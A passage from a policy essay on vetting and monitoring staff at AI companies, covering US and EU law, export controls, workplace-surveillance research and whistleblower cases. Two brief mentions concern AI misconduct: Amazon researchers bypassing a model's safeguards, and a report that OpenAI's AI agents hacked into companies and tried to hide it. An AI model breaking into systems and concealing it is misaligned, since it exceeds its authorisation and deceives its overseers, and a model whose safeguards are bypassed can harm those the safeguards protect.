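The narrow definition of access would be the easiest part of the nuclear programs to adopt. A company could list the jobs in which someone could copy model weights or alter a training run without anyone noticing, and certify only the people in those jobs. A technician who replaces a disk while a qualified colleague watches would not need certification. This would cover far fewer people than the draft SL5 standard, which would screen even SenL-1 staff.

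Before adding a new kind of post to the Energy Department's program, a manager must also consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and adopt them if practicable. Suppose 200 engineers at an AI company can download a full set of weights, but only 20 need to. Removing access for the other 180 would do more for security than psychologically testing all 200, and would barely affect the work of those who lost it.

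A short list works less well for research ideas, because far more people know them. Like enriched uranium, model weights don't occur in nature, so guarding the places that hold them is worthwhile. But a thief who takes one copy of the weights can make as many more as they want, just as someone can grow a pathogen from a small sample. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so a company can't detect a theft by taking inventory.

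The military's legal powers are much harder to copy. The Defense Department can look at service members' health records without their permission, and drug testing is mandatory. The law limits what a private employer may ask about health, and even the Pentagon needs authorization to obtain the records of civilians and contractors. Many AI researchers would also refuse to sign such an authorization because they can find work elsewhere. An AI company could, however, limit who sees medical details, as both programs do. A doctor outside the insider-threat team could tell the company only whether someone should pause sensitive work, and for how long.

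The company also needs enough trained people to cover for anyone it removes. Suppose it has 30 weight custodians and suspends three each year for three months each. On average, fewer than one would be away at any time, which the company could manage. But if only three people understand the system that loads weights for customers, suspending one leaves only two who do. Training a fourth person would make it easier for their manager to act on warning signs.

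An airman who loses certification can often move to another military job at the same rank. A weight custodian may have no equivalent job to move to, and colleagues will probably guess why they left. The company could reduce the damage by keeping people on full pay during a suspension, as the Energy Department's rules allow, and by agreeing with them in advance on other work they could do. Staff would also be more likely to report their own problems honestly, because an engineer who expects to lose their career over a drinking problem will probably hide it.

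The Energy Department's hearing is a good model for giving written reasons, setting deadlines and letting someone outside the employee's chain of command hear the case. An AI company should be more cautious about resolving every doubt against the employee, a rule that is easier to defend for someone who handles a nuclear explosive. A manager's loss of confidence alone should not be enough to remove anyone, especially a safety evaluator.

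## What the law allows an employer to collect and act on

Few US laws completely ban private employers from monitoring their staff. Most limit what an employer may ask, require it to tell people what it is doing, or restrict how it uses the answers. The limits are tightest on lie detectors and health questions, and loosest on logging activity on company computers. This roughly matches the evidence on what works, since systems that detect unusual file access have a better record than attempts to judge character. The rules on foreign staff are the least settled, as Anthropic learned in June 2026.

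### Background checks in California

Most leading US AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the employer must first explain the nature and scope of the investigation in a document that contains nothing else, and get the person's written consent. Anyone who ticks a box on the form receives a copy of the report within three business days of the employer getting it. They can also inspect the agency's file, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*.

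An applicant who is a spy can also tick the box. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) argued that the act in effect prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, helps companies resist economic espionage. If a report mentions an applicant's unexplained income from a foreign university, a real agent who reads the copy learns what the company knows, and the agent's employers can prepare the next applicant better.

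The act is less of an obstacle than Lyons suggests. It doesn't forbid the check, and it exempts reports that an employer orders because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. If an engineer appears to be copying model weights, the company can hire an outside investigator without telling the engineer. The exemption doesn't cover routine checks on new hires, and Lyons has a point about those. But the act mostly regulates outside agencies, so a company could use its own investigators instead, though the company must generally hand over any public records they collect.

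California's legislature was concerned about ordinary mistakes and identity theft. Its findings, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786*, stress privacy and accuracy, and state that people "are best protected if they are automatically given copies" of reports about them. Suppose an agency investigates a researcher named Wei Zhang and credits him with a paper on missile guidance by a different Wei Zhang. He could correct the mistake with one email if he saw the report. Otherwise, he would lose the job offer without learning why, and the next lab to use that agency might also turn him down.

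The act is poorly suited to continuous vetting. A 2019 bill, available on LegiPlex, would have let employers obtain a single consent for ongoing reports, and its drafters thought the law had to change to allow this expressly. The relevant section was last amended in 2010, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1786.16*. A cautious company would therefore ask for consent before each new report, though the request would also warn a spy that a check is coming.

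### Questions about money, crime and health

A California company would have to cut a good deal from the "Private SF-86," the background form in the draft SL5 standard.

California law allows employers to use credit reports only for certain kinds of job. These include jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover a custodian of model weights but not a cook in the company cafeteria. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that the employer must tell the person which exception it is relying on. The restriction applies only to credit reports, so the company could still ask applicants about their debts and rely on their answers.

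California employers generally can't ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. They can't ask about an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction unless the case is still pending. Most also can't ask applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. A private program that imitates a clearance wouldn't qualify for that exception.

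Under the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, the medical questions an employer can ask depend on the stage of hiring or employment. Before making a job offer, an employer can't ask anything likely to reveal a disability. Between the offer and the first day of work, it can ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person starts work, a medical question or examination must be related to the job and justified by business necessity. A psychological test designed to reveal mental illness counts as a medical examination.

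If Marta, the hypothetical custodian of model weights, gets divorced, the company can't send her to a psychiatrist just because divorce is stressful. It would need objective evidence that a medical condition was impairing her work or making her dangerous. Federal regulators accept periodic medical examinations for some public safety jobs, such as firefighting, but it is unclear whether guarding model weights is similar enough to qualify. A company would find it hard to copy the yearly psychological interview in the Energy Department's program without a change in the law.

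### Polygraphs

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. It exempts government employers, so the CIA can test its officers. The government may also test some contractors' staff who do intelligence or defense work, but this does not let an AI company with a classified contract test its other employees. Other exemptions cover certain security firms and drug companies.

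The exemption for investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, could allow an AI company to ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to what was lost and the company reasonably suspects they were involved. The company must explain its grounds in writing at least 48 hours before the test. The employee can refuse, and the company can't fire them for refusing or failing unless it has other evidence. California separately forbids employers to make the test a condition of keeping a job.

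These rules allow a polygraph only when the company already has a few plausible suspects, which is when a failed test is most informative. The act also covers other devices used to judge honesty, so using software to rate an applicant's truthfulness from their voice would probably break the law.

### Logs and risk scores

Federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor the systems they own, especially when staff have agreed to it. California is stricter about recording confidential conversations and requires everyone taking part to consent. An AI company there can log every file an engineer opens, but secretly recording engineers in a meeting room, even to catch a spy, could be a crime. The company also can't demand the passwords to their personal social media accounts, though it can ask for posts relevant to a misconduct investigation.

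The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees' data since January 1, 2023. Employers must say what they collect and why, and collect no more than is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Employees can ask to see and correct what the company holds about them. The state's attorney general has said this includes inferences the company draws about them, so an employee might be able to see a foreign-influence assessment even if the company's own staff wrote it.

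New regulations under the same act cover automated decisions. Since January 1, 2026, a company has had to assess the privacy risks before it starts using software to infer traits such as an employee's reliability or behavior from systematic observation, as many insider-threat systems do. Starting January 1, 2027, a company that lets software make a significant decision, such as suspending or firing someone, must give notice beforehand and explain the decision on request. It must also let the employee opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The notice can leave out details that would help someone evade security.

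These 2027 duties apply only if the software replaces human judgment or comes close to it. They don't apply if a reviewer understands the score, considers other evidence and has the authority to disagree. Nearly every company will have such a reviewer on paper. Human reviewers don't always follow the software, since police supervisors in Los Angeles and Denver closed most flags without action, but a junior analyst may hesitate to clear someone who could later turn out to be a thief.

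On October 1, 2025, California's Civil Rights Council added rules that apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. If someone sues, it can matter whether the employer tested the system for bias. A company would struggle to defend a score that rises with every call to a relative abroad if it had never checked which employees the score flagged.

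### Taking away access or a job

Most employees in California work "at will," so a company can dismiss them without proving misconduct. It still can't dismiss them for an unlawful reason, and two federal bans on discrimination restrict how it treats foreign staff.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, and people can sue over a neutral-looking rule that harms one group much more than others if the employer can't justify the rule. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids many employers to discriminate by citizenship status when hiring or firing. This ban protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. An employer can treat people differently by citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not because of a general worry about espionage.

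Misreading the export rules can also be costly. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had cited export compliance to make permanent residents show a foreign passport before starting work. The export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens, so the passport requirement served no legal purpose.

Title VII has an exception for jobs subject to a national security program under a federal statute or executive order. An employer can refuse such a job to someone who doesn't meet the program's requirements. An AI company's private vetting scheme doesn't qualify, however closely it copies the government's form.

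The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Suppose ten engineers use a company chat channel to organize a protest against credit checks, and the monitoring software marks them as disgruntled. Suspending them for the protest would probably be illegal, and watching the channel to find out who is involved might be too. The company could still act against an engineer who posted model code there. The law doesn't protect supervisors, who may include many senior researchers who run teams.

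### Monitoring staff in Europe

An engineer in Dublin or Paris has stronger protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. An employee's consent rarely counts, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. The signed acknowledgments in the SL5 draft would therefore do little to meet this requirement. A company would normally rely on its legitimate interest in security and have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate.

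Criminal record checks need specific permission in EU or national law, which complicates the background checks that the EU's code of practice for AI companies recommends. Employees can generally ask to see their files, and an employer can't usually dismiss someone through a fully automated decision. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used them in decisions about their jobs. An insider-threat file that records employees' divorces, debts or drinking could be very similar to those notes.

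The EU AI Act also bans software that infers employees' emotions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. According to the European Commission's guidance, it does not cover analyzing the wording of messages. An employer could therefore track shifts in the tone of someone's emails, as INSA suggests, without breaking this ban, but could not use software to infer their mood from their voice on calls.

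The act also treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior as high-risk. Employers must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus move the date to December 2, 2027. A system that ranks employees by risk probably falls into this category, but one that blocks every unapproved transfer of model weights, whoever attempts it, may not.

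### Showing technology to a foreign colleague

Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this a deemed export. A chip company that needs a license to send a design to China also needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in San Jose.

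The deemed export rule doesn't apply to naturalized U.S. citizens or U.S. permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. Separate rules for weapons-related technology count every country where a person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is treated only as Canadian under the deemed export rule, but as both Iranian and Canadian under the weapons rules.

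Most AI work involves no controlled technology, and in May 2025 BIS rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the control list. But a model can produce controlled information on demand, and an evaluator who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive some. Just Security therefore recommends that AI labs log staff prompts and model outputs instead of tracking who opened which stored files as other industries do.

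A company that needs a license must apply separately for each foreign employee and keep them off the controlled work while it waits. The arms rules set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, so a lab might have to exclude them from some weapons tests however well it has vetted them.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, a Commerce Department letter barred foreign nationals from accessing either model without a license, including "foreign national Anthropic employees," according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

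According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Nobody had accused an employee of anything. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but even a serious weakness in a public product would be an odd reason to cut off the engineers who could fix it.

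The Commerce Department often sends companies confidential letters requiring a license for particular exports, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. That letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but it also covered Canadians and Germans.

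Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as releasing its technology, because the user sees only the answers, not the weights or source code. The government could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them, but the export rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The government's argument is much stronger for employees who work directly with the weights. An order limited to them would have had a firmer legal basis and affected far fewer people.

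Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that a letter of June 26 let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5. The letter also ended the license requirement on Mythos for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the text quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 lasted until June 30, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could in principle use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

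Better vetting would not have spared these employees, because the order was based only on citizenship. Similar restrictions could return. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected, according to reporting cited by Just Security.

### Proposals to change the rules

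The government could do the vetting, as Memorandum 11 allows, and give the company only a recommendation. There would then be no commercial report to hand over. Thiergart and colleagues suggest companies might need classified contracts or new legal authority to make this work.

One objection is that people could lose their jobs over evidence they never see. This happened to William Greene, an engineer who helped run a military contractor. He lost his clearance and his job in 1953 over statements from informants he could not question. In 1959, the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure, and the next year President Eisenhower ordered hearings for contractors' staff in most such cases. An AI engineer whose employer acts on an informal government recommendation could have fewer rights than those staff unless Congress or the president provides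 for a hearing.

Lyons instead wants Congress to override California's reporting act and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Just Security suggests a narrower version that would lift only the procedural requirements, and only for defined, sensitive AI jobs.

Even the narrow version would remove a protection against mistakes, and Lyons gives no example of a check that the act stopped. The narrow version might also fail to keep the reports secret. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of an agency's report before rejecting them because of it, and California's privacy act could still apply to assessments the company writes itself. Congress would have to override or amend several laws to guarantee secrecy, and each change would make errors harder to correct. A better compromise might let companies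 withhold the source of an allegation while still telling applicants what was alleged.

Companies could also judge foreign staff by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality, the approach Just Security favors. A French researcher secretly paid by a foreign intelligence service would then face more scrutiny than a Chinese researcher with no such ties. This fits discrimination law better than a nationality rule and needs no new statute.

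But foreign contacts can be a proxy for nationality. A rule that counts regular trips to China will mostly flag people with family there, and an employee could challenge it as national-origin discrimination. The employer may still need an export license for an employee who passes the review, because that requirement depends on citizenship. A trained agent will avoid suspicious contacts, or at least avoid reporting them.

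Lyons proposes a more specific test, in which the government would publicly designate organizations it believes recruit spies, and knowingly taking money from one would become a crime. An employer could then ask every employee, American or foreign, whether they receive such payments. Asking this is fairer than asking whom they telephone, but it depends on the government designating the right organizations, and a spy would still lie. Lyons would also protect researchers who report that a foreign state is pressuring them.

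## Effects on trust, recruitment and the reporting of wrongdoing

A legal monitoring program can still make a company less secure. Staff may resent it, good candidates may take jobs elsewhere, and people who notice something dangerous may keep quiet. Research in ordinary workplaces suggests that monitoring makes behavior slightly worse. The evidence of harm is stronger from the times when the US government treated Chinese-born scientists as possible spies, and many leading AI researchers in the United States are Chinese-born.

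### Stress and performance

Most studies of workplace monitoring concern software that measures how hard people work, not software that looks for spies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 73 samples and about 17,500 people. Monitored people reported more stress, with a correlation of 0.19 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of that size would put about 58% of the monitored staff in the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with 42% of the others.

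Monitoring has little or no effect on performance. Ravid and colleagues initially found that monitored people did their main tasks slightly better, except when the employer gave no reason for watching them. In 2023 they published an expanded analysis of 94 samples and found no evidence of improvement. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, also found no effect on performance, but they found slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more stress. The extra stress appeared in real workplaces but not in laboratory experiments. In one experiment they discuss, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which does not closely resemble a job.

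An average effect of zero can hide opposite reactions to monitoring. Liu et al. ran an experiment, a workplace survey and a ten-day diary study, and concluded that monitoring makes people feel like objects, and that some respond with hostility and do worse work while others concentrate on the problem and do better. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) surveyed 223 employees in China and found that more monitoring went with better performance, even when the monitoring was meant to prevent misconduct. A survey can't establish that the monitoring caused the better performance.

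Insider-threat teams aren't trying to raise output, so the lack of a performance gain doesn't count against a monitoring program. Stress is more of a problem because these teams often treat it as a warning sign. A program that makes everyone a little more stressed will also make harmless people look a little more suspicious.

### Whether monitored people break more rules

Siegel and colleagues also pooled 11 samples, totaling 2,815 people, on misconduct such as loafing, wasting company resources and mistreating coworkers. Monitored people broke slightly more rules. With the correlation of 0.09, about 54 of every 100 monitored people would be in the half of the workforce that breaks more rules, compared with 46 of every 100 unmonitored people. The correlation varied a good deal between studies. If it varies as much between workplaces, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in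 more than a quarter of them.

Ten of the 11 samples came from outside the laboratory, where it is hard to tell what causes what. For example, a manager whose team keeps breaking rules has more reason to monitor it. The misconduct figures also relied on employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers, and few people will admit to a serious theft on a questionnaire.

In *Stripped of Agency*, a paper in the Journal of Management, Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and four colleagues tested whether monitoring causes misconduct or is only a response to it. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees, and those who were monitored reported more unapproved breaks, deliberately slow work and theft of office equipment. They then gave about 200 other employees a series of tasks with a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.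 Thiel's explanation, reported in The Hill's *Employers who spy on their remote workers*, is that watched people start to feel that whoever is watching them is responsible for their behavior.

Press coverage made the result sound larger than it was. Mellor (2022), in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, presented it as a Harvard study, apparently because Harvard Business Review had published a summary. Thiel spoke of "a strong correlation" in BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, but Siegel and colleagues' pooled estimate, which included this research, was only 0.09. The experiment is good evidence that surveillance can backfire on a short task with little at stake. It is much weaker evidence about stealing model weights, which could lead to prison.

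An experiment at a telemarketing company found the opposite. Callers earned bonuses for the pledges they collected, not counting any that the company checked and couldn't confirm. The criminologist Daniel Nagin and three economists had the company report fewer bad pledges than it had found, so that callers would think it was checking less. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, cheating rose, although many callers did not take advantage. This experiment involved real jobs and real pay, so it is probably a better guide to deterrence than Thiel's.

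The same person could have both reactions. An engineer might never try to copy model weights because the company logs every transfer, but ignore the rule about personal laptops because the monitoring is annoying. Such shortcuts would also make the system less accurate, since each one adds an odd log entry for someone to review.

### Fair treatment as a security measure

Nagin and colleagues found that the callers who cheated when checks seemed weaker tended to be those who thought the company treated them badly. Thiel likewise reports that monitoring did less harm where employees considered their company fair. Both findings support the case for what security researchers call positive deterrence, giving people fewer reasons to harm their employer. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute argued for it in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing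 Insider Threats* (2016). In their small survey, organizations that supported their staff better tended to have fewer deliberate insider incidents. The respondents ran insider-threat programs, however, and may not be the best judges of how well their employers treat other staff.

Supportive management, like counseling, is more likely to stop someone with a grievance than a recruited spy. But the spy's colleagues may be more willing to report something strange if they trust the company.

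A company can also make monitoring less unpleasant. Ravid and colleagues found that staff had better attitudes toward monitoring that was more open and less invasive. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests explaining the rules clearly enough that people see the software as a substitute for a human supervisor and not as extra scrutiny. The paper also cites research in which electronic surveillance provoked resistance, and people who felt this resistance were more likely to say they intended to misbehave.

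Explanations may reassure job candidates less than current staff. In a 2017 study described in Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, people were less willing to accept a job at a heavily monitored company and thought the company less ethical. The usual justifications for monitoring did not improve their opinion of its ethics. The participants were judging a description, however, and the salary and colleagues at a leading AI lab might outweigh the monitoring for someone with a real offer. The effect probably matters most when two labs make similar offers and only one asks the candidate to list foreign relatives.

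### The polygraph dispute at the weapons laboratories

In March 1999, Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist, amid press reports that China had stolen a warhead design. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets but never with passing them to another country. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count. The judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him.

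Lee had committed a serious breach by copying a large amount of weapons code to an unsecured network and to portable tapes. Computer records could prove the copying, but the polygraph results were disputed. An examiner working for the Energy Department tested Lee in December 1998 and concluded that he had passed. The FBI later reviewed the same charts and decided that he hadn't.

The department responded to the scandal by proposing polygraph tests for thousands of laboratory staff. Scientists objected overwhelmingly at public hearings in 1999, and a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, wrote a critical review of the evidence. Many of the scientists, who evaluated evidence for a living, objected to having their careers depend on a test they considered unscientific, whereas unions usually object to being watched.

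Some Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of jobs at the laboratories. The New York Times reported in July 2000 that Asian and Asian American scientists were staying away from them. That summer, two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, examined a separate incident at Los Alamos, in which two computer drives had disappeared from a vault. They concluded that the Wen Ho Lee case, the search for the drives and the new security rules had together badly hurt morale and productivity.

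Nobody measured how many scientists left because of the Department of Energy's polygraph program, and the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee may have done more to discourage people from working at the department's laboratories. The department sharply cut the program after the National Research Council's review. It could have arrived at the smaller program with less damage if it had listened to its own scientists in 1999.

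### What the China Initiative did to researchers

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. Many of its cases instead accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or appointments. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021, and only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the program in February 2022. It denied that bias had driven the prosecutions but acknowledged that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

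*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to do research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran the survey, and frightened people were probably more likely to answer. The percentages may therefore be too high for the whole group, but even half those rates would be a serious problem for an employer.

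Research output suffered too. Ruixue Jia and colleagues examined a related campaign in which the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. They used the publications of more than 113,000 US scientists to compare those who had collaborated with scientists in China to those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others, especially as measured by citations. This is better evidence than the survey because it doesn't depend on who chose to answer. But the pandemic and worsening relations between the two governments also disrupted work with China, so the investigations may not explain the whole decline.

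A brief from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. China was also offering generous salaries and laboratories at the time, so some would have left anyway.

These effects matter a great deal to AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. The June 2026 export order, which briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models, gave researchers from abroad another reason to wonder whether they had a future in the country.

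Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 700 of them from abroad, and one of the 1,000 will steal something this year. If 3% of the foreign researchers leave because of intrusive questions about their relatives and travel, the company loses 21 people and may still not catch the thief. The questions could be worthwhile if they were likely to prevent a catastrophic theft. But the company would also have to consider where those 21 people go, because they would take their knowledge with them.

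The United States made a mistake when it treated the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as a security risk. Qian, who was born in China, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance over alleged communist ties, which he denied. It kept him under close restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

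### Why the same tools find spies and whistleblowers

Suppose a safety evaluator at an AI company believes that managers have hidden a dangerous test result. She opens reports from a project that isn't hers, downloads 40 pages late in the evening and contacts someone outside the company. A spy or someone leaking a product plan to a journalist might do the same. These people differ in their reasons and in who receives the documents, but a file access log usually doesn't record either.

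This problem is worse if people preparing complaints outnumber harmful insiders. In the earlier example, five people at a company of 5,000 would steal or sabotage something in a year. If 50 others collected documents to support a complaint about safety, and the system detected 80% of each group, it would flag four harmful insiders and 40 people with a complaint. Better detection would not help, because the system would already be correct that these 40 people had collected documents outside their usual work.

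Monitoring can harm a whistleblower even if the company never punishes anyone. Once an analyst has opened a monitoring alert about an employee who is preparing a complaint, the company knows who that person is and roughly what the complaint will contain. Managers could then move the employee to another project, or prepare their answer before a regulator contacts them. An anonymous hotline gives little protection if the company can search its logs for everyone who opened the document the caller described.

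### Government programs and whistleblowers

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put monitoring software on the computers of several staff scientists who had told Congress that the agency was approving medical devices that could expose patients to dangerous radiation. The agency said it was looking for the source of leaked commercial secrets. The software took screenshots and captured messages to congressional offices, lawyers and journalists. A contractor later accidentally posted about 80,000 pages of this material on a public website. Several of the scientists lost their jobs and sued, though the FDA denied retaliating against them.

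The FDA had a legitimate reason to look for leaked company secrets, but it collected far more than it needed, including employees' discussions of their complaints about the agency. An AI company investigating a leak to an outside safety group could easily do the same.

Monitoring can expose whistleblowers even when nobody is looking for them. In 2014 the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies told Congress in letters that the CIA's routine counterintelligence monitoring had picked up emails between congressional staff and officials who handled whistleblower complaints. Most of the emails were about pending complaints. The public learned of this only in 2018, when Senator Chuck Grassley secured the letters' release. The letters don't show that the CIA punished anyone, but a CIA employee who read them would have good reason not to report wrongdoing by email.

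President Obama ordered federal agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programs in 2011, after an Army analyst gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff later asked the FBI how its program would avoid mistaking whistleblowers for threats. By his account, the officials replied that whistleblowers would register as whistleblowers. Someone deciding whether to report a superior is unlikely to register first if the insider-threat team can see the list.

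Congress, courts or a contractor's error exposed these cases. They can't show how often agencies misuse monitoring, and most insider-threat staff may never come across a whistleblower. Fewer outsiders have the power to demand a private company's records, so similar misuse at an AI company would be harder to discover.

### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites an October 1 Wall Street Journal report that the three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).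 The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

The three fired employees denied misconduct in an open letter on October 8 to OpenAI's safety committees and other advisers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared that OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their warning that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings.

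The dismissals drew more suspicion because of the researchers' work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. NPR notes that over the summer OpenAI's own AI agents had hacked into companies and tried to hide it. Information about such incidents is sensitive because it could embarrass the company or help an attacker, but it is also what outside safety researchers most need to see.

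Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to make the models safer, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly against people who criticized it. The public cannot settle the question because it does not know what the three shared, what the rules allowed, or how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. The people who say colleagues are frightened have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since safety staff regularly work with outside testers and may no longer know how much they can tell them.

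Within ten days, OpenAI's staff learned of three dismissals over confidential information and the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room. There is no public evidence that the dismissals and the arrest were connected, but given the timing, some employees could reasonably have concluded that it was risky to send anything to anyone that month.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a safety planning document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said that he had earlier warned the board about the company's weak protection against foreign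 spies, and that OpenAI had given this warning as a reason for firing him. OpenAI disputed that.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

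The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor or an engineer who discovers a danger by chance. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists or outside safety organizations. Sharing information with an outside safety group, as OpenAI accuses the three researchers of doing, would therefore not by itself qualify, even if the information revealed a real danger.

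Older California law protects any employee who tells the government or someone in authority at the company about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the older law would protect an engineer in any department who reported that the company had skipped a test it had publicly promised to run. But an employee who believes the framework itself is too weak has no violation to report.

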